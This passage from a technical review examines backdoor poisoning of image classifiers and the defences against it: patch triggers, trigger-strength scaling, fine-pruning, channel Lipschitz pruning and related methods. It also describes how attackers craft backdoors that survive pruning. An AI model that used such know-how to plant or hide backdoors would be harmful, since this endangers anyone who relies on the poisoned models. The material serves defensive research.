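Even here, the output on a stamped image wouldn't stay exactly the same. A stamped ship still contains a ship, so as the network gets better at recognising ships, the "ship" score on the stamped image rises too. The attack still works as long as the "airplane" score stays higher, which is a much weaker requirement than an unchanged output.

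Zhang and colleagues also prove a looser result for networks that violate the condition. Let r_b and r_c be the average squared errors on stamped images before and after clean training, and Δ the change that clean training makes to the output on a stamped image. Then

r_c ≤ 2r_b + 2E[Δ²],

where E is the average over stamped images. This follows from the inequality (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q². They then show that E[Δ²] is at most a constant times the squared overlap between the gradients on clean and stamped images. If the overlap is small, the backdoor must survive. They also take a large overlap to mean that clean training weakens the backdoor, but an upper bound can't establish that.

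### Testing the condition

Zhang and colleagues computed the average loss gradient for a batch of 1,024 stamped images and for a batch of clean images, then measured the angle between the two gradients.

| Training data | Epoch | Clean accuracy | ASR | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, mixed with clean images | 10 | 71% | 100% | 72.4° |
| Patch, mixed with clean images | 100 | 94% | 100% | 78.8° |
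| Patch for 10 epochs | 10 | 73% | 100% | 70.7° |
| then clean images for 100 more | 110 | 91% | 100% | 72.6° |
| Composite attack | 10 | 82% | 93% | 40.0° |
| Composite attack | 100 | 92% | 94% | 43.0° |
| No poison | 10 | 78% | – | 31.1° |
| No poison | 100 | 94% | – | 42.3° |

The researchers count angles of about 70° as orthogonal, a convention from earlier work on networks that learn tasks in sequence. This standard is loose, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31, whereas two random directions in a network with some 11 million weights would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°. The angle between the gradients for the patch and the main task is much larger than the angles for the unpoisoned network, but the two gradients still point partly in the same direction.

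When the angle between the two gradients is below 90°, a small step that lowers the clean loss also slightly lowers the loss on stamped images. Clean training would begin to undo the backdoor only at angles above 90°. This may explain the backdoor's survival better than orthogonality does, although both explanations apply only to small steps.

The measured angle also differs from the quantity in the theorem, which involves the gradient of the output on each stamped image and the whole distance the weights move. The measurement compares two averages at a single moment. The linear approximation is also accurate only if the gradients hardly change during training, which seems unlikely over 100 epochs that raised clean accuracy by 18 percentage points. The two-stage experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem that the backdoor persists.

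The angle also doesn't explain how fast a trigger is learned. For the patch, it was 78° at a poison rate of 1%, 79° at 10% and 80° at 50%, but Li and colleagues found that the loss on stamped images fell noticeably faster at higher poison rates. The composite attack, which combines features of existing classes, had an ASR of 93% after 10 epochs even though its angle was only 40°.

The angle seems to reflect how much the backdoor shares with the main task. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks so that the patch worked only on images of one chosen class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°. Such a network has to recognise the class as well as the patch, so the backdoor relies on features that the main task also uses.

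### A nearly linear rule beside the image's content

Another of their measurements suggests that the rule is very simple. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on stamped images. They added random noise to the inputs of this small sub-network and fitted a straight line relating the changes in each layer's output to the changes in its input. For the patch, the line explained 99% of the variation at both epoch 10 and epoch 100. For an unpoisoned network, it explained 46% at epoch 10 and 47% at epoch 100.

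A ReLU passes positive values through unchanged, so a neuron that is strongly active on every stamped image behaves linearly. Choosing the most active neurons therefore tends to raise the score, but the unpoisoned network's much lower score suggests that this choice doesn't fully explain the result.

A network that learns the rule still encodes information about the rest of the image. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the mutual information between the input image and the activations of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer during training. Mutual information is zero if the activations are the same for every image, and it grows as different images become easier to tell apart by their activations. They added random noise inside the network because the measure would otherwise stay constant throughout training.

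At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, stamped images quickly formed a separate cluster. The cluster later split into smaller ones, and its mutual information stayed higher than that of clean classes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network learns the patch first and later also encodes what each stamped image originally showed.

The stamped images come from all ten classes, so they start out more varied than the images of any one class, which could affect this comparison. But blended images are equally varied, and their mutual information still fell almost to zero as they shrank into a compact cluster. The network therefore seems to keep more of the content of stamped images than of blended ones. This fits the stamped ship above, where the network still recognises the ship but the patch outweighs it.

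### How strong a trigger has to be

If the rule is close to linear, a very small model may capture part of what happens. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a single artificial neuron, which they can solve exactly, to find how strong a trigger must be when only a few images carry it.

The data have two classes, whose images scatter around the centres +μ and −μ with Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a fraction π of the images in the positive class, adds the same vector αv to each and changes their labels to negative. Here v is the trigger's direction and α its strength. Because π is a share of one class, the poison rate over the whole dataset is π/2. The classifier is

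f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and it assigns an image to the positive class if f(x) is above zero. The term w·x is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term measures how far the image lies along a direction u, which acts as the neuron's one learned feature. Training chooses the values that minimise the squared error.

With frozen features, β is zero and only w and c can adapt. This represents networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Each poisoned image lies a distance α along the trigger direction, and there are π of them, so the fit tilts w against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test image also lies a distance α along that direction, and its output therefore falls by about

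πα × α = πα².

The attack succeeds once this drop makes the output negative. To keep πα² constant as π shrinks, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With learned features, u points along the trigger (after a correction for the noise). On a triggered image u·x is then about α, and its square is about α². The fit now sets β to a negative value proportional to πα², the share of poisoned images times how far they stand out on the squared feature. The squared term therefore lowers the output by about

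πα² × α² = πα⁴,

and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

If the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned images, the trigger must be √100 = 10 times stronger with frozen features but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with learned features.

The formulas for rare poison also give absolute trigger strengths. If an unpoisoned classifier separates the classes with 93% accuracy and the attacker wants an ASR of 90%, then at π = 1% the trigger must be about 25 times the standard deviation of the noise with frozen features, but only 6 times with learned ones. At π = 0.01%, the figures are 251 and 19. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case, because the poison's first effect on it is proportional to π². The ASR can't reach 100% however strong the trigger is. Its ceiling is the same with frozen and learned features, and is about 98.5% in this example.

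The result depends on u aligning with the trigger. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction would typically overlap with the trigger by less than 2%, so the squared term would be almost useless. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with the rest of the model at π = 10%, its overlap with the trigger was 95% for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. Training therefore aligns u with the trigger, but less closely than the derivation assumes.

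This analysis covers how much poison an attack needs, not how fast the network learns, because the formulas describe the weights that minimise the loss and don't include training steps. They also treat the trigger as a direction added to the image. A stamped patch replaces pixels instead, so a white square changes a dark picture a lot but barely changes a picture of a white lorry.

White pixels are already at their maximum value, so a white patch can be made stronger only by making it larger. On a black background, the length of the vector the patch adds to the image grows with the square root of the patch's area. By that rough measure, a trigger 10 times as strong as the 3×3 white square would cover 900 of the 1,024 pixels, and one 3.2 times as strong would cover about 90.

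The tests of the two scaling laws don't close this gap. Seddik and Seddik measured the averages and covariances of pairs of classes, such as CIFAR-10's ships and birds, and then generated artificial Gaussian data with the same statistics. Their trigger was a pattern spread over the whole picture. The fitted exponents were near −1/2 and −1/4, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real photographs behave this way. In a separate test with neural networks, a network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison level than the same network with frozen features.

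### Training with too strong a trigger

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues fix the strength at test time and vary it only in training in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). In generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function, the ASR rises with the trigger strength used in training up to a point and then declines. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18.

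The two results are compatible. In Seddik and Seddik's frozen version, the classifier's weight on the trigger direction is roughly proportional to πα / (1 + πα²/2). As α increases, the weight peaks at α = √(2/π), about 14 noise standard deviations at π = 1%, and then falls. A small weight is enough to detect a very strong trigger, but it makes the classifier barely respond to a weaker one.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tested actual patches in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They raised the weight of the poisoned images in the training loss from 0 to 1, retrained the classifier to its optimum at each value, and recorded its loss on triggered test images. The slope of this loss against the weight, measured at zero, shows how readily the classifier begins to learn the backdoor. "Faster" learning here means learning at a lower weight, not in an earlier epoch.

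The triggers were 3×3 patches on handwritten digits and 8×8 patches on CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers were simple ones, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and for CIFAR-10 they used features from a network pretrained on other photographs. They learned the backdoor more readily when the trigger was larger, when more images carried it, and when regularisation (a penalty on large weights) was weaker. With enough regularisation, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean images while the attack failed.

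Cinà and colleagues explain this by arguing that a classifier needs a considerably more complex decision rule to accommodate a backdoor. This is compatible with the view of the patch as an easy shortcut. A white square is easy to detect, but treating it as an exception to everything else the classifier has learned makes the rule more complicated. A strong enough penalty on complexity can therefore prevent the classifier from keeping the exception.

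### A short branch picks up the patch

The most direct evidence on early learning comes from Zhu and colleagues' *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They placed a two-layer branch beside a WideResNet-16-1. Both receive the image and feed the same final classifier, and the prediction is the average of the two sets of probabilities. Early in training, the branch had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the deeper network. The two also differed in their features. After one epoch, most stamped images formed a tight cluster in the branch's features, while in the deeper network's features they were more scattered, often near images of their true classes.

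Their explanation is that all stamped images share the same square and label, so the images' gradients point in similar directions and add up. If the 13 or so stamped images in a batch all push the weights the same way, the total push is 13 times that of one image, compared with only about √13, or 3.6, times if they push in unrelated directions. This applies to any network, with or without an extra branch, and is the closest any of these studies comes to directly explaining why the patch is learned early.

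It doesn't explain why the short branch learns the patch before the deeper network does, since both receive the same images. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer the simplest feature that predicts the labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that when several features in an artificial dataset each predict the label perfectly, a network relies only on the simplest. For one such dataset, they proved that this happens within a constant number of training steps.

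A poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset doesn't meet those conditions, because 90% of the images lack the patch and the network also has to learn the other features. The result makes it plausible that a network learns simple features first, but doesn't prove that it learns patches first.

Zhu and colleagues add that a shallow branch is more sensitive to simple patterns, which they state as an inequality but don't derive. The branch's layers also contain an attention step, which multiplies the features by a learned spatial map and so concentrates the gradient on the patch. This step can't be essential for patches, because their defence worked equally well against BadNets without it.

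Before training, the gradients measured at the outputs of the branch and the deeper network were almost equal in size and direction, for both clean and stamped images. Over the first six epochs, the branch's gradient on stamped images grew to more than 20 times that of the deeper network. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1.

Much of that ratio may come from the way the two parts are joined. Let p be the probability that one part gives to an image's label, and q the probability from the other. Since the prediction averages the two, the gradient on the first part's score for the label has size

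p(1 − p) / (p + q).

Suppose the branch gives a stamped ship a probability of 0.6 of being an airplane, while the deeper network gives it 0.02. When the two probabilities are averaged, the gradient on the deeper network's airplane score is 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.62, or about 0.03. If the deeper network trained alone, the gradient would be 0.98. Averaging therefore sends nearly all of the training signal to whichever part is ahead, which doesn't happen in an ordinary network because it has no second branch. The branch's early lead is the more informative result, because the two parts started even and averaging could enlarge the lead only once the branch was ahead.

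The lead is also temporary. With ordinary training the deeper network eventually learns the patch too, and its final ASR was 99.91%.

### Trapping and Removing

Zhu and colleagues use this temporary lead in a defence called Trapping and Removing. The defender adds a branch to the network before training, keeps the backdoor inside it during training, and discards it at the end. For a convolutional network, the branch has one layer for each time the main network halves the image's width, so it has two layers for a WideResNet-16-1 and three for a ResNet-18.

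The first epoch is ordinary training. After that, the defender adds four terms to the loss:

- one makes the two parts produce dissimilar features for the same image;
- one makes their predicted probabilities differ;
- one keeps each part's features away from the other's average features for the same label in the previous epoch;
- one keeps the branch's features close to its own averages from the previous epoch, so that it holds on to the backdoor.

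The defender also stops weighting the two parts equally. For each image, the main network's share of the prediction is

E_main / (E_main + E_branch),

where E is the entropy of that part's probabilities, so the less certain part gets more weight. Some easy clean images end up in the branch early on. Since the branch is confident about them, the main network gets most of the weight and has a chance to learn them. The same rule initially sends stamped images to the main network too, but the four extra terms stop it from copying the branch's answer.

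This weighting matters mostly for clean accuracy. With fixed equal weights, the attack success rate (ASR) was also 0%, but clean accuracy was only 82.22%, because removing the branch also removed some of what the network had learned about clean images. Giving the main network 90% of the weight raised clean accuracy to 88.71% but left an ASR of 92.28%.

With the full method, the ASR of the patch on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.93% to 0.00%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.46% to 89.85%. On a ResNet-18, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.00%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.36% to 94.11%. When the dataset contained no poison, the method lowered the WideResNet's clean accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Training took 1,332 seconds with the defence and 1,052 without it. The ASR stayed below 2% in tests where the attacker knew about the defence.

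Zhu and colleagues also list results for ABL against the same attack, but the figures exactly match those Li and colleagues published in 2021, so ABL probably wasn't rerun under identical conditions.

As with ABL, the ASR doesn't measure whether the network classifies stamped images correctly, and Zhu and colleagues don't report robust accuracy. The extra terms reward the main network for disagreeing with the branch, even if its prediction is wrong. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the branch assigned a stamped image to the target class with near-certainty, and the main network assigned it with even greater certainty to another class, which they call incorrect.

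They also tested the defence on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, using ImageNet photographs and a branch of six transformer blocks. On the largest of the three models, at a 10% poison rate, the defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.27% to 0.08%. With a single-block branch, the ASR fell to 2.69%. These transformers had learned the main task from clean data before training on poisoned data, so the result doesn't show that a transformer trained from scratch would learn the patch first.

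## Fine-pruning: removing neurons that stay silent on clean images

Defences based on learning speed don't help someone who downloads a trained network. Fine-pruning needs only the network and a small set of clean images. The defender runs the images through the network, removes the neurons (here, whole channels) that rarely respond, and then briefly trains the remaining network.

### Neurons that respond only to the sticker

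Fine-pruning builds on a finding by Gu and colleagues that stickers activated three groups of neurons in their road-sign network. They averaged the last convolutional layer's activations over clean signs and over signs with a sticker, then compared the two averages. The sticker did not affect the rest of the layer. Gu and colleagues think the first layer had no dedicated sticker filter partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector over several layers.

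A second experiment gives some evidence that these neurons also influence the prediction. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by a factor k. They then reused the convolutional layers in a classifier for Swedish signs, training only the final layers from scratch on clean images. Without amplification, the Swedish classifier was right on 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of stamped ones. Its accuracy on stamped signs fell to 45.1% with k = 20 and 30.8% with k = 100.

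Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%. In the 2019 version of the paper, Gu and colleagues call these neurons "backdoor neurons" and describe multiplying their biases as well as their weights. A ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero on an image still outputs zero after both are multiplied. The drop in clean accuracy therefore suggests that the backdoor neurons responded to some clean Swedish signs.

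In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet image classifier trained on German road signs, with a small square as the trigger. They summarised the activations of the layer's 128 neurons in three ways: their sum, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the highest value. The trigger raised the upper end of all three measures, but the highest value rose most. This suggests that the trigger strongly activates a few neurons, because a slight increase across the whole layer would show up more in the sum.

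They then removed the neurons with the highest peak activations, which lowered the ASR from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. A stricter threshold lowered the ASR only to 42.99% and reduced clean accuracy by another four points. The neurons removed first evidently carried part of the backdoor, but the trigger still worked on almost half of the stamped signs without them.

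### Pruning from the least active neuron upward

Finding neurons that respond strongly to a trigger requires the trigger, or at least a reconstruction of it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed a method that needs only clean images:

1. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. The defender switches off the neuron with the lowest average and measures clean accuracy again.
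3. The defender continues with the next lowest, and stops once clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 4% in their tests.

Fine-pruning removes neurons from the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect. This stage takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network, not train it.

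Pruning has roughly three phases. In a layer with 100 neurons, for example, 72 might be idle on every image, 6 might respond only to the trigger, and 22 might respond to clean images. Removing the 72 idle neurons changes neither clean accuracy nor the ASR. Removing the next 6 disables the backdoor without changing clean accuracy. After that, the defender is removing neurons that the main task needs, so clean accuracy falls and the defender stops pruning.

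Liu and colleagues tested this on a face network, a road-sign network and a speech network. The face network was trained to recognise 1,283 people in images from YouTube videos. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which the attacker superimposed on the faces of 180 people in the training data so that the network would identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person. The sunglasses cover more of the image than a typical corner patch, but like a patch they are fixed, visible and localised. Pruning the face network reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0%.

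The road-sign network had a Post-it note as its trigger, and pruning reduced its ASR from 98% to 35%. This attack was untargeted: the attacker wanted any wrong answer, not a particular one. Liu and colleagues therefore define the ASR differently, as

ASR = 1 − (accuracy on stamped signs) / (accuracy on clean signs).

With a clean accuracy of 85%, an ASR of 98% means that the network classified about 2% of stamped signs correctly. If pruning left clean accuracy at about 81%, an ASR of 35% means that it classified about 53% correctly. This 35% isn't directly comparable with the face network's 0%, because the sign network's ASR includes every mistake on a stamped sign, while the face network's includes only images misclassified as one chosen person.

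For the speech network, the trigger was a noise pattern added to recordings of spoken digits. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 13%, which supports the method but provides no evidence about patch triggers.

### Why the attack survived until most of the layer was gone

In all three networks, the ASR dropped sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. For the road-sign network, which has 256 neurons in that layer, this range is 174 to 210 neurons. The late drop does not necessarily mean that the backdoor occupied most of the layer, which would contradict what Gu and colleagues saw.

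However, the number of neurons a defender removes before the attack fails depends on the order of removal. In the layer of 100 described above, the attack would still work after the defender removed 72 neurons, even though only 6 are involved in it, because most of the neurons removed first are idle.

The number of neurons that must be removed depends heavily on the order of removal. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) first reconstructs the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to a given class. It then ranks neurons by how much this pattern changes their activation and removes the most affected first. In four networks backdoored with a white square, removing at most 8% of the last convolutional layer brought the ASR below 1% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. In the road-sign network, 8% is about ten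 of that layer's 128 channels.

One of the four was a face network with the same basic design as Liu and colleagues' and trained on the same faces. The triggers differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the high percentages in *Fine-Pruning* are much more likely to come from the pruning order than from sunglasses needing ten times as many neurons as a white square.

Redundancy may also delay the drop. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they switched off all but the 1% of neurons most affected by the trigger in the layer just before the output. Yet in the road-sign network, they had to remove about 30% of that layer to bring the ASR close to zero. The layer has 512 neurons, so about 5 were enough to run the backdoor, but a defender had to remove about 150 to stop it. Lower-ranked neurons could evidently take over when the top ones were gone.

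If the backdoor neurons were completely silent on clean images, their average activation would be zero, like that of permanently idle neurons, and the ranking could not separate the two. The late drop in attack success could mean that the backdoor neurons respond slightly to clean images. It could also mean that the defender removes them in a random order among the idle ones, and that the last few are enough to keep the attack working. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations.

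### Clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker must control training and know that the defender will prune inactive neurons. They can then make the network learn both the main task and the backdoor using only neurons that clean images activate. The other neurons are idle decoys, which the defender removes first, leaving the backdoor untouched.

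In the face network, about 84% of the layer's neurons were then dormant on both clean and triggered images, and the rest were active on both. In the other two networks, the attack confined both behaviours to between 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons.

Pruning alone no longer worked. The face network's ASR eventually fell, but by then its clean accuracy was below 23%. For the speech network, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. The road-sign network's ASR stayed high even as pruning damaged its clean accuracy. Before any defence, the attack on the road-sign network was slightly less successful than the ordinary version, with an ASR of 90% instead of 99%. In the other two networks, it was as successful as the ordinary version.

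One neuron can both help classify clean images and detect the trigger because its ReLU output can vary in size. Suppose its output h is between 0 and 2 on clean images and 10 on stamped ones. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(h − 3) then outputs 0 on every clean image and 7 on every stamped one. The first neuron is active on clean images, so its average activation doesn't make it look suspicious. Liu and colleagues also mention that the trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean images normally activate.

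### What fine-tuning adds

The full defence prunes the network and then fine-tunes it by training it further on clean images with a small step size. Neither step is reliable alone, but Liu and colleagues argue that each compensates for the other's weakness.

Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a dormant backdoor neuron unchanged because the neuron outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Clean training can't change the weight on a silent white-square detector for the same reason. The neuron's incoming weights get no gradient either, because a ReLU passes none back while its output is zero. Pruning removes such neurons. The pruning-aware attack avoids pruning by moving the backdoor to neurons that clean images activate, but those neurons receive gradients, so fine-tuning can change them.

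The table gives the ASR in each of Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |

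Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose in the road-sign network, from 84.9% to 87.3% under the ordinary attack.

The road-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary attack but more than halved the attack success rate of the pruning-aware one. Adding pruning helped much more against the ordinary attack than against the pruning-aware one.

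The results for the other two networks fit this explanation less well. In the face network, fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor, which it shouldn't have been able to do if the backdoor depended on neurons that received no gradient. Those neurons may have been slightly active on clean images, or changes elsewhere in the network may have been enough to disable them. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

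Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack, since pruning removes only decoy neurons. Yet in the speech network, the attack success rate was 52% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning, possibly because the defender keeps pruning until clean accuracy drops, and so also removes neurons that the clean and backdoor tasks share.

The face result also doesn't carry over to other patches. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their white-square networks on clean images for one epoch, in most cases using a tenth of the training data, and the ASR stayed above 93% in all four. It was 95.10% on the same collection of faces where Liu and colleagues got 0%. Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving, which could explain some of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept its patch backdoor through 100 epochs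 on clean images, so longer training isn't always enough.

Liu and colleagues also did not test an attacker who prepares for both pruning and fine-tuning. They point out that such an attacker would need to supply weights close to a solution that fits clean images well and still contains the backdoor, and they could not rule out that such weights exist. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help the defender, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch. Attackers who control training have since found ways to spread a backdoor over many neurons. Fine-pruning has also done worse on newer networks, even without an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced clean accuracy on their road-sign network, and it is less effective against patches on a ResNet-18.

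### What dormancy reveals about the encoding

A neuron that is silent on clean images may carry a backdoor, but most such neurons in these experiments were silent on triggered images too, and clean images alone aren't enough to distinguish the two kinds. Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. In the ordinary attacks on the face and road-sign networks, the attack success rate collapsed after pruning while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level, so the backdoor depended on neurons that the main task hardly used. This result doesn't show how many such neurons there were, or whether they were completely silent on clean images.

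A backdoor doesn't have to use neurons that stay silent on clean images. The pruning-aware attack avoids them, and backdoors seem to share some neurons with the clean task even when the attacker doesn't arrange it. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed one filter at a time from backdoored ResNet-18s and measured how the loss changed on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Under BadNets and five other attacks, removing certain filters increased both losses, so those filters contributed to both tasks. They counted any increase above zero, however small, so their plots are better evidence of some overlap than of a large one.

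*DF-LoGiT* (2026) provides a more extreme case, with a different kind of network and trigger. It builds a backdoor directly into the weights of a vision transformer, and the neurons that implement the backdoor are among the most active in their layers on clean images. Pruning the least active neurons first would therefore remove these last.

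## Which channels of a ResNet-18 carry the patch, and how pruning finds them

Fine-pruning looks for a backdoor indirectly, by ranking channels by how weakly they activate on clean images. A researcher who has the trigger can instead measure how strongly each channel responds to it. A defender normally doesn't have the trigger, so newer pruning methods try to find the same channels from the weights alone or from a few hundred clean images.

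### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced trigger-activated change (TAC) to measure this reaction. For channel k of a given layer,

TAC(k) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖,

where the sum runs over the images x in a test set D, T stamps the trigger onto an image, and F_k(x) is the channel's output map. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the last stage of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each map has 4×4 = 16 numbers. If the white square changes one of them by 3, another by 4 and the rest not at all, that image contributes √(9 + 16) = 5 to the average.

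TAC has no sign, so a channel that the patch suppresses can score as high as one that it activates. It also depends on the size of the feature map, so comparing channels within a layer is safer than comparing them between layers. The formula takes F_k before the ReLU, so a change from −10 to −2 counts as 8, although the next layer receives zero both times.

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch and plotted the TAC of every channel in each layer. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) later plotted the TAC of the 512 channels near the end of the network for a range of attacks. TAC was much higher in the backdoored networks than in clean ones, and a few channels again stood out.

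Late in the network, a channel with a high TAC doesn't necessarily detect the square. Once earlier layers have detected the square, the network starts to treat a stamped ship as an airplane, so channels that respond to real airplanes may also have a high TAC.

### CLP: looking for unusually large weights

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), the defence that Zheng and colleagues built on this finding, uses no images at all. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. For a channel, it is the smallest number L for which

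‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. If x′ is the stamped version of x, averaging both sides over the test set gives

TAC(k) ≤ L · (average size of the change the trigger makes to an image).

The white square changes 27 pixel values by at most 1 each, so the change has a length of at most √27, or about 5.2. A channel with a small L therefore can't have a high TAC. A large L doesn't guarantee a high TAC, because L describes the most damaging possible change to an image, which may look nothing like a white square.

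The exact L is hard to compute for a deep network, so CLP uses an upper bound. Each earlier layer and the channel itself can stretch a difference by at most some factor, and the bound is the product of these factors. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP can compare them using only each channel's own factor.

To get that factor, the defender merges batch normalisation into the filter's weights, then arranges the weights as a matrix with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter. The defender then computes the matrix's spectral norm, which is the most it can lengthen a vector. This takes little computation, but only approximates the norm of the full sliding convolution. The derivation also assumes a plain chain of layers, while a ResNet has connections that skip some layers.

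CLP then prunes every channel whose norm exceeds

μ + u · s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and u is the only setting the defender has to choose. Suppose a layer has nine channels with a norm of 1.0 and one with a norm of 3.0. The mean is 1.2. The squared deviations are 0.04 for each of the nine and 3.24 for the outlier, which average 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. With u = 2, the threshold is 2.4 and the outlier goes. With u = 3, the threshold is exactly 3.0 and the outlier stays.

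Making that outlier larger wouldn't help. If its norm is 1 + d, the mean is 1 + 0.1d and the standard deviation is 0.3d, so the outlier is always exactly three standard deviations above the mean. In a layer of n channels, a lone outlier can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The narrowest layers of a ResNet-18 have 64 channels, which puts the limit at 7.9, so u = 3 can work there.

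A large group of outliers can still escape pruning because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. In a layer of 512 channels, u = 3 removes a group of 51 equally large outliers but not a group of 52, assuming all the other channels have equal norms. CLP thus depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a small share of each layer's channels.

Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18 with a 10% poison rate, CLP lowered the ASR of the patch from 100% to 1.38% and clean accuracy from 93.86% to 93.46%. At a 5% poison rate, pruning lowered the ASR to 6.42% and clean accuracy from 94.29% to 92.33%. (One of their tables lists the 1.38% under a 1% poison rate, but the table's 1% and 10% rows appear to be swapped, since their description of another attack fits the table only if they are.) The whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on a CPU.

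They describe CLP as robust to the choice of u, but their tests on other networks only partly support this. The best value for a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was about 9, which didn't work for the others. They recommend values between 3 and 4 for most architectures, yet used 5 for Tiny-ImageNet. Pruning too much can also raise the measured ASR, which reaches 100% for some attacks as u approaches 0 and CLP removes nearly all channels. A network with so few channels may give every image the same label, and if that label is the target class, the ASR is 100% with or without the trigger.

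### Why backdoor channels tend to have large weights

In Zheng and colleagues' plots, most of the channels with an extreme TAC also had an unusually high norm. Xu and Koffas attribute this to training, which has to increase the weights of backdoor channels to make those channels respond strongly to the trigger. This is plausible for a small patch, because a signal from nine pixels has to outweigh the rest of the image.

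Channels that matter for the main task also have large weights, so a large norm alone doesn't identify a backdoor channel. In their work on magnitude-based pruning, Li, Jiang and Yi therefore compared each filter's weights with its usefulness, measured by how much the loss on clean images rises when the filter is removed. Weight decay shrinks weights that don't help lower the training loss, so a filter's size should roughly follow its importance to that loss. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of the same usefulness, presumably because part of their weight serves the trigger.

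Their defence gives each filter i a mask m_i between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and minimises

(loss on clean images) + λ Σ m_i · ‖w_i‖,

where ‖w_i‖ is the size of the filter's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a large filter is expensive, so its mask stays high only if clean images need it. CLP makes no such check and can prune a large filter that the main task depends on. Li, Jiang and Yi report that this penalty is enough on its own to remove BadNets backdoors. It didn't fully remove some more advanced attacks, which appear to leave backdoor filters with smaller weights that resemble redundant ones.

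More evidence comes from FT-SAM, a defence that fine-tunes the network to shrink unusually large weights. In Xu and Koffas's tests on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the patch's ASR from 100% to 2.84%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 43.96%. They compared the weights before and after FT-SAM and found that a few of the 512 channels near the end of the network had changed far more than the others.

### ANP: provoking the backdoor without its trigger

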